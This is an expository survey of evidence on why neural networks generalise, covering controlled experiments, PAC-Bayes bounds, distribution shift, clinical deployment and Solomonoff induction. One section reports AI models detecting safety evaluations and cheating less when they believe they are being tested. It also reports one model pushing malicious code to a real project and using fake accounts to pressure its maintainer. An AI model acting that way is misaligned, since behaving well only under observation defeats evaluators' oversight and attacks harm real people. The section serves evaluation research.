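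## Controlled experiments on neural networks

Fast training of large neural networks finds rules that do well on new data, even though a network's hypothesis class is so large that the classical bounds are vacuous. To explain this, theorists have added further assumptions, for example that training favours simple rules or that wide networks behave like infinitely wide ones. Researchers can check such assumptions by training thousands of networks and changing one thing at a time.

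### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly changes a network's adjustable numbers, its *weights*, to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. Then they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The images now carried no information about their labels, so there was no pattern to learn.

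| Network | Weights | Test error, real labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

On the real labels, all four networks had a training error of zero. They also memorised the random labels almost perfectly, taking only a small constant factor longer. After training on random labels, they did no better on new images than guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time. The result was similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels but classified only 0.11% of new images correctly, compared with 59.8% after training on the real labels.

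This rules out explanations that depend only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples, because they give the same bound for both datasets. With random labels, the true error exceeds the training error by about 90 percentage points, so a correct bound must allow a gap at least that large. Such a bound is useless for the real labels, where the gap for Inception is 14 points. Bounds based on the VC dimension fail for this reason, as do bounds based on *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the rules in a class can fit random labels, and *uniform stability*, a worst-case form of algorithmic stability that does not depend on the labels. An adequate explanation must refer to the data, either directly or through some property of the trained network that differs between real and random labels.

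Zhang and colleagues also switched off *regularisation*, the standard measures against overfitting, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. Without it, Inception's test error rose from about 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and by 18 percentage points on ImageNet, where the network still did far better than chance. Regularisation helps, but it can't be the main reason these networks generalise.

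The experiment doesn't refute any theorem. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a guarantee that covers every distribution requires a simple class, but a learner can do well on one distribution without such a guarantee. The experiment also doesn't identify which property of real photographs matters. The same puzzle arises with linear models. Zhang and colleagues fitted all the training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a linear model on fixed transformations of the images, and the model's test error was 1.2% without regularisation.

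A network trained on random labels can learn properties of the images as well as memorise the labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second because the networks had learned these properties. Under other conditions it hindered the second, because the later layers had become too specialised.

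### The limits of uniform convergence

The agnostic proof relies on *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability, the error on the sample is close to the true error for all rules in the class simultaneously. After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to save the method by counting only the rules that SGD tends to find, such as those with small weights.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first tested how uniform convergence bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until the networks classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. With m examples, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error to about 37% of its earlier value while multiplying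 the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds grew because they contain *weight norms*, which measure how large the weights are or how far they moved during training, and these norms increase with the amount of data. The problem was less severe when SGD processed more examples at a time.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no refinement of the class can help. Their simplest example is a linear classifier:

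1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label, and D coordinates of random noise that is symmetric around zero. D is much larger than the number of examples m.
2. Gradient descent produces a rule that scores each input. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score of the correct label. The noise adds a random amount with mean zero and, if D is 1,000 times m, a standard deviation of about 1. The rule is almost always right.
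3. On a training input, the noise adds about 32 to the correct score, because the rule has absorbed the noise of that very input.
4. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example. The noise contributes −32, the total is −28, and the rule gets every example wrong.

The reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original, so uniform convergence has to cover the case where the rule learned from one is tested on the other. In that case the rule gets every example wrong, although its true error is close to zero. The best possible bound is therefore close to 1, even if the class contains only rules that training would output and all of them have true error close to zero.

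A similar failure occurs in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although its error on random test points was small and kept falling with more training data. They conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training points.

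Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument has limits. It applies only to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The task with the spheres is also artificial. But the result does refute the assumption that a bound must become useful once the class contains only the rules training finds.

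### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

Many theories of generalisation identify a number, calculated from a trained network, that should be small when the network generalises well. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested 40 such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. Repetitions and a second dataset of photographed house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training at the same loss each time, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in generalisation.

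They then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by *generalisation gap*, the difference between true and training error. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Bound from spectral norms (how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 |
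| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 |
| Path norm (weight products summed over all routes through the network) | 0.37 |
| Sharpness (how little the weights must change to spoil the fit), scaled to the weights | 0.48 |

The first four measures point in the wrong direction. The positive values also need care, because a measure that depended only on a network's depth and was otherwise random would have scored 0.36, almost as much as the path norm. Jiang and colleagues therefore also changed one setting at a time and averaged the correlations. On this test the path norm scored 0.31 and the depth-only measure 0.11, so the path norm reflects more than depth.

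Because averages can hide systematic failures, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked for the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They trained networks under 1,000 combinations of settings, ten times each, and evaluated 24 measures on about 1.6 million comparisons. In each comparison, two networks differed in one setting, and the measure was used to predict which generalised better. Every measure gave the wrong prediction every time for at least one pair of settings.

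This is a strict standard, and a measure that fails it may still be useful. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and some based on PAC-Bayes theory worked for a large share of the changes in depth and width. But a theory that claims to explain why networks generalise shouldn't fail consistently when someone adds a layer. Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to illustrate the difference between a useful measure and an explanation. A valid bound on the classifier's error depends on the size of its weights, yet doubling all the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The size of the weights results from the data and the training method, and shrinking them afterwards wouldn't reduce the error.

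More recent work found the same weakness with smaller changes to the training setup. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. With ordinary SGD, its path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the path norm was near 0.1 and moved up and down. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it above 100,000. The test error hardly changed. Zhang and Louis want researchers to check every new measure this way before using it as an explanation.

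### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds don't need to cover all rules equally. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution P over networks, the *prior*. Training then produces another distribution Q, which may depend on the data in any way. With n independent examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

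Both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P. Compression bounds are a special case. If Q is a single network that takes b bits to describe in a code fixed in advance, one can choose P so that KL(Q‖P) is b × ln 2. A network with a short description then gets a strong guarantee, regardless of how it was found.

For the Inception network in the random-label experiment, n is 50,000. Storing its weights at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits. With δ = 0.01, the square root is then about 19, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would require describing the network in 1,427 bits, or 178 bytes.

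The formula passes the test that the VC dimension fails. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces all of them almost never has a shorter description. The square root is then at least 1.07, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. The bound can be useful only if the labels have enough structure to allow a much shorter description.

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first useful bounds of this kind for deep networks. The networks had millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. The method searches for a distribution Q that makes the bound small. If a network still works after random changes to its weights, Q can be broad and therefore closer to P. The guarantee covers a network that draws its weights at random from Q, which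 isn't quite the network that SGD produced.

Language models presented two further obstacles. Their usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct next token, which has no upper limit, and their weights take billions of bits to store. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by smoothing the predictions so that no token gets a probability near zero. They solved the second with extreme compression and obtained bounds for models with nearly a billion weights, but the compressed models generated poor text.

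The next advance was to count tokens instead of documents. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 4 bits each and its training data contain 2 trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens. For a loss between 0 and 1, the square-root term in the bound is about 7 if n is the number of documents and 0.22 if n is the number of tokens. Tokens in a text aren't independent, so the original proof doesn't apply. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses martingales, the fair games that also appear in tests of exchangeability, and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. The guarantee is narrower because it compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the preceding text. It therefore covers new continuations of the training texts but not new documents.

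*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, explains why such bounds can improve for larger models. Developers who use their computing budget efficiently increase the number of weights and the number of tokens roughly in proportion, so the ratio inside the square root stays about the same. In a sharper version of the bound, two other quantities shrink as models grow: the variation in loss between tokens, and the accuracy lost by storing weights in fewer bits. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses a shorter code based on self-generated training data. For models trained on a fixed 2 billion tokens, its bound improves with model size, as the actual test loss does. It is also tighter than the bound from an idealised version of the earlier 4-bit method in which compression loses no accuracy.

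Researchers have also applied the formula to methods used after the main training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats the original model as given, so only the change to its weights needs a short description. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the performance of automatically optimised instructions. If the prior makes every instruction equally likely, a 20-token instruction from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a KL term of about 216. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this adds 0.34 to the error bound. If the prior concentrates on natural-sounding text, so that each token has only about 20 plausible values, the added amount falls to 0.19.

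These PAC-Bayes bounds are a real achievement, but a fresh test set is a simpler way to certify that a classifier's error is low. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 10,000 fresh test images, the true error of any classifier is at most 1.5 percentage points above its test error with 99% confidence, and no compression is needed. The main reason to want a PAC-Bayes bound is that it might explain why the error is low.

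The evidence on that point is mixed. Zhang and Louis examined the terms of a 2022 version of the compression bounds for image classifiers. Most of the bound's numerical value came from the training error of the compressed network, which was large even though the original network had almost none. The KL term barely changed with more data, both for easy digits and for harder photographs. The bound was tight mainly because it measured how much the compression had damaged the network.

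Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The proof holds for any prior and any distribution of the data, but the bound is small only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Calling those networks "simple" doesn't explain why they are compressible, because the length of a description depends on the language. The rules given by the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, yet they form a class with infinite VC dimension. Classical bounds are tighter for smaller classes, whatever their members look like, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual network to good predictions. We must therefore also assume that real data suit the chosen prior. A small bound confirms that assumption for one dataset, after training, but doesn't explain why it holds.

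### Infinitely wide networks

A network becomes much easier to analyse if the number of units in each layer grows without limit. Under suitable random starting weights, the outputs of an untrained network then follow a *Gaussian process*: for any set of inputs, they have a joint bell-curve distribution that one can calculate from the architecture. In one standard version of the limit, training moves each weight so little that the network f with weights w stays close to a linear model,

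f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ are the starting weights and the gradient ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the output. The gradient acts as a fixed set of features. The idealisation thus assumes that a real network doesn't learn important new features during training.

Zhang and Louis checked this indirectly. They used the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide ResNet-50 to estimate the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels, and derived a PAC-Bayes bound from it. The bound rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels, ranked digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs in the correct order of difficulty, and tracked how quickly the error fell with more data. On these tasks, simplified to two classes, the infinite network predicted the finite network's behaviour better than several measures computed from the finite network's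 own weights.

Older results from Zhang and colleagues suggest a limit to what fixed features can do. On CIFAR-10, a model with fixed features computed from raw pixels had a test error of 46%, about the same as trained networks with one or three hidden layers. With features from a random, untrained convolutional network, the error was 17%, or 15% with regularisation. Inception, which learns its features, reached 14% without regularisation and 11% with it. The comparison isn't controlled, since the architectures differ, but it fits the view that fixed features account for much, though not all, of the performance on small images.

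Researchers now use the infinite-width limit as a reference point. Zhang and Louis say that their bound can't account for the training method or feature learning, and that modern networks often operate far from the limit. They count how and when finite networks outperform infinite ones among the most important open questions. Applying theorems about the limit to a large language model requires showing that the model is close to it.

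### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than twenty years, doesn't require infinite width. It deals with models in which many different weights give the same predictions, as is normal in neural networks. Most of its results describe a *Bayesian learner*, which starts with a prior over the weights and updates it on n examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, summarise its central formula. The learner prefers the region around a solution u for which

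n × L(u) + λ(u) × ln n

is smallest, apart from lower-order terms. L(u) is the average loss on the examples, and λ(u) is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity.

The coefficient λ is small when many nearby weights are almost as good as u. Suppose a network has one weight w and the excess loss is w². The weights with an excess loss below 0.0001 form an interval of length 0.02, and λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 0.2 and λ is 1/4, so the second solution counts as simpler.

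Since n grows faster than ln n, the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. For example, if a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 100, the formula implies that the learner prefers the simple solution up to about 104,000 examples and the complex one after that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see this as a danger for AI safety, because the learner may prefer a simpler, unintended solution for part of the training even if the training data favour the behaviour that developers want.

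Applying this to real networks requires assuming that SGD finds roughly the weights a Bayesian learner would prefer, and that more training steps have a similar effect to more examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that SGD doesn't necessarily behave this way. They point to experiments on small language models, which first learned which word tends to follow another, then longer word sequences, and only later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text or match nested brackets. This order fits the theory's prediction that simple solutions come before complex ones. But other theories also predict that networks learn the strongest patterns first, so the order alone doesn't show that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner.

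The bound of Zhang and Louis offers some independent support, because it uses the probability that random weights fit the data, which is a Bayesian quantity. The bound agrees with the errors of trained networks, which suggests that SGD and a Bayesian learner often find rules of similar quality. It can't show whether SGD switches between solutions when the formula predicts it will, because the probability is estimated in the infinite-width limit and doesn't depend on the course of training. For now, singular learning theory provides testable hypotheses about training but doesn't guarantee its outcome.

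### How far the results carry over

The two large studies comparing generalisation measures show how much results can depend on the networks tested. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. Dziugaite and colleagues used the same dataset and found none that did much better than chance on average. Most networks in the first study used dropout, which switches off random units during training, while those in the second did not. The studies also varied the settings over different ranges, and only the second discarded differences small enough to be noise. This left 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths, because making these networks wider hardly changed their error.

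A single reliable counterexample refutes the claim that a measure explains generalisation in every setting, but agreement on thousands of image classifiers supports the claim only for similar architectures, sizes and data. The networks in the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 had fewer than 2 million weights, and their test images came from the same collection as their training images. A language model has billions of weights, and repeating its training thousands of times with different settings is impractical. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from small models and assume that the same explanation holds at both scales.

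## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the controlled experiments tested networks on images from the same collection as the training images. Researchers can check the assumption that future cases will resemble the training and test data by collecting new data or following a system after its release.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the process used to make the originals. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection of small pictures, and two graduate students did the labelling that paid workers had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, taken from about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to confirm the labels, as the original team had.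 They then tested classifiers published over the course of a decade on the new sets.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, new test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, older method with random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every classifier did worse, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The increase in error is the sum of three parts:

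- *Adaptivity*: researchers had tuned their models on the original test images for years, so the error on those images may be lower than the true error.
- *Distribution*: the new images may come from a slightly different distribution.
- *Luck*: a random sample may happen to contain hard images. With 10,000 images, this accounts for about 2 points at most, even at 99.99% confidence.

The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new tests, and each point of accuracy that newer models had gained on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If adaptivity were the main cause of the lower accuracy on the new tests, later models should have lost the most, because their designers had more chances to tune them. The results are therefore strong evidence that overfitting did not grow with each year of competition, though adaptivity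 could still have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

The better classifiers may have lost fewer percentage points because they started with higher accuracy, not because they are more robust to change. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and difficulty follows a bell curve. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same distance on a scale of standard deviations. A fall of 0.45 on this scale takes the best CIFAR-10 network from 98.4% to 95.5% and the random-features method from 85.6% to 73.0%, which almost exactly matches the measured results.

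Small choices in assembling a test set greatly changed measured accuracy. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr pictures, all with correct labels but with different average *selection frequencies*, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its labelled class. Accuracy was 11.8 points below the original test on the version with an average of 0.73, 3.2 points below on the version with 0.85, and 2.1 points above on the version with 0.93. This 14-point range is about as wide as the range between all the convolutional networks in the study that improved on AlexNet.

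The first version was meant to match the original test, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that it didn't. About ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. Suppose someone wants coins that always land heads and accepts every coin that does so ten times in a row. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass, and if nearly all the candidates are fair, many of the accepted coins will be too. The Flickr pool likewise contained many unclear pictures, and some passed by luck. When 40 new workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the first version's. After correction for this bias, the unexplained part of the drop fell from 11.7 points to 3.6.

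So most of the drop came from harder pictures, and the classifiers' fragility is less mysterious than it first seemed. The correction also shows how hard the assumption is to satisfy. A careful team tried to reproduce a distribution and checked the result, but still missed a difference large enough to lower accuracy by several points.

### Underspecification

Two models with the same test score may behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a conflict between the test and the intended use, as when a network learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. The best model for that test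 data is the wrong one for the clinic. In an underspecified problem, a model that suits both the test and the intended use may exist, but other models score just as well on the test.

To demonstrate this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations across copies in brackets.

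| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNets will typically be about half a percentage point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on distorted ones. Higher average accuracy doesn't remove the variation between copies. BiT was far more accurate than the ResNets on all the distorted images, but its copies differed more than the ResNets did when the contrast was low.

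The same thing happened in a medical application. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies agreed closely on photographs from camera types in the training data, but less closely on those from a type not in the data. In a similar test on skin conditions, copies differed in accuracy for one skin type, but D'Amour and colleagues consider that result exploratory.

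None of this violates a learning guarantee. Testing on more images from the same source would only confirm that the copies perform equally well on such images. To choose between them, a developer has to know in advance which change matters, such as a new camera, and test for it.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

In 2018 the hospital software company Epic Systems released a program that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Epic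 had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The program raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

The AUC may have been lower at Michigan because its patients differ from those in Epic's data. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives another explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is of little use to a clinician who has missed it. Singh says that Epic's analysis used a different definition but wasn't wrong. On this account, the labels meant different things in development and evaluation,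 which could have lowered the AUC even if the patients had been the same.

Differences between hospitals matter as well. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 patient visits in four hospital systems. The original program's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The updated version, which Epic released in 2022 and each system had adjusted to its own past patients, did better everywhere:

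| Hospital system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients above that score who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These AUCs roughly match the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for the update. But a hospital that copied Emory's alert threshold of 37 could miss many more cases than Emory does. The program did best where more cases began in the emergency department, and those cases are probably easier to predict than infections that patients develop during a complicated hospital stay. Alerts may also have prompted some of the antibiotic and laboratory orders that count towards the definition of sepsis, although the sepsis rate stayed about the same.

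Interpreting an AUC requires knowing what the evaluation counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the updated program when the evaluation counts patients and 0.62 when it counts individual predictions.

### Language models and changing prompts

More recent studies have found both patterns from the image benchmarks in language models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded benchmark questions. The rewording exposed weaknesses that had not shown up on the original questions, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Unlike with the image classifiers, scores on older benchmarks seemed more inflated, possibly because the questions were in the training text. The reassuring result about overfitting to ImageNet may therefore not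 apply to models trained on much of the internet.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines how real users' requests differ over time, between groups of users and between regions. It covers 192 shifts and 81 models trained for the purpose. Even moderate shifts were associated with large performance losses, 73% on average. The models were trained on 4.68 million prompts in total, so this figure may not apply to general-purpose assistants with far more varied training. The result is a serious warning for companies that train a specialised model on their first customers' requests.

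### When a model recognises a test

A newer problem is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect evaluations.

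This makes the test cases a biased sample. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 20% of all others. If it recognises 96% of the test cases, its developers will measure a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%.

If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate in use is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 19%.

A hundred times as many tests would give a more precise estimate of the 1.8%. The developers could instead look only at the cases the model didn't recognise. 10,000 tests would include about 400 of these, enough to estimate the 20% to within about 4 percentage points. But this works only if those 400 cases resemble real tasks. The developers must also be able to identify them, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

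Underspecification makes the difficulty worse. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get the same test results. Training that rewards good results on recognisable tests doesn't favour the first over the second.

How often a model recognises tests doesn't determine how much its behaviour changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

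In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect directly by adding one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, so it can't show how common such a large effect is.

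OpenAI found the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how AI agents react to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, improving its behaviour if the stated purpose was correct and worsening it if the purpose was false. A test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is. The example above is too simple, because behaviour depends on what the model takes the test to be about.

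A model can also mistake reality for a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so its mistake about reality can't fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

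### Finding out which assumption failed

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these investigations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or better recognition of tests. Good test results fit both explanations, so they can't show which is correct.

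Observation often can't show which of several changes caused a result. D'Amour and colleagues could attribute the differences between their networks to the random seed because they had changed nothing else. The patients, the definition of sepsis, the timing and the hospital's routines may all have differed between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The study of user prompts has the same limitation, since it can't establish which change in the prompts caused a loss that accompanied a shift.

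Observation can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. Experimenters choose which change to test, such as pixelating images, and few would have thought to vary how hospitals bill for sepsis. Observation and experiment work best in sequence. Hsu and Arnesen first measured the gap between evaluation and real use, which showed that something was wrong, and then changed the instructions to find a likely cause.

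The main drawback of observation is that people rely on the system in the meantime. A test of exchangeability can shorten the delay if the relevant scores are available immediately, but hospitals often learn only later who had sepsis. The Michigan results appeared three years after Epic released its program, and in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

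## Conceptual arguments that the world is learnable

Experiments and field studies cover particular systems and data. Anyone using a learner on a new problem also needs a reason to expect patterns there, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that mathematics alone can't provide one. Computer scientists, physicists and philosophers have therefore looked for general reasons to think the world has the regularities learners need.

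### Solomonoff's prior over programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting any sequence of bits that a computer could generate. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run every program, and feed it random bits as its program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x:

Q(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

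where p stops as soon as it has produced x. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to the sum, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. After x, the predicted probability of a 1 is Q(x1)/Q(x). Sequences with short programs get more probability, so the method looks like a mathematical version of *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof of the guarantee. The proof uses the same logarithmic loss as language models, here measured in bits, so each fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1 bit.

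1. Q is a weighted sum over a huge class of processes, including every process whose probabilities a computer can calculate. If process i has weight w and gives x the probability μ(x), then Q(x) is at least w × μ(x), because the other terms can't be negative.
2. A predictor's total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability it gives to x. Taking logarithms therefore shows that Solomonoff's predictor loses at most log₂(1/w) more than process i does.

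If specifying the process takes k bits, w is 2^(−k) and the extra loss is at most k bits, however long the sequence. For k = 1,000 and a million predictions, the extra loss averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction.

Suppose this process generates the data. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities then add up, on average, to at most (k ln 2)/2, or about 347. So Solomonoff's predictor will be off by more than 10 percentage points at most about 34,700 times, on average, even if the sequence never ends.

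### Objections to Solomonoff's argument

The program lengths depend on the programming language. Any two universal computers can simulate each other, so switching between them adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translating program. That number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two computers, which weakens defenders' argument that the choice of language hardly matters. For any billion-bit file of noise, someone can design a universal computer that prints it when given a very short command, so the file counts as simple on that computer. Sterkenburg adds that for any two versions of the predictor, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

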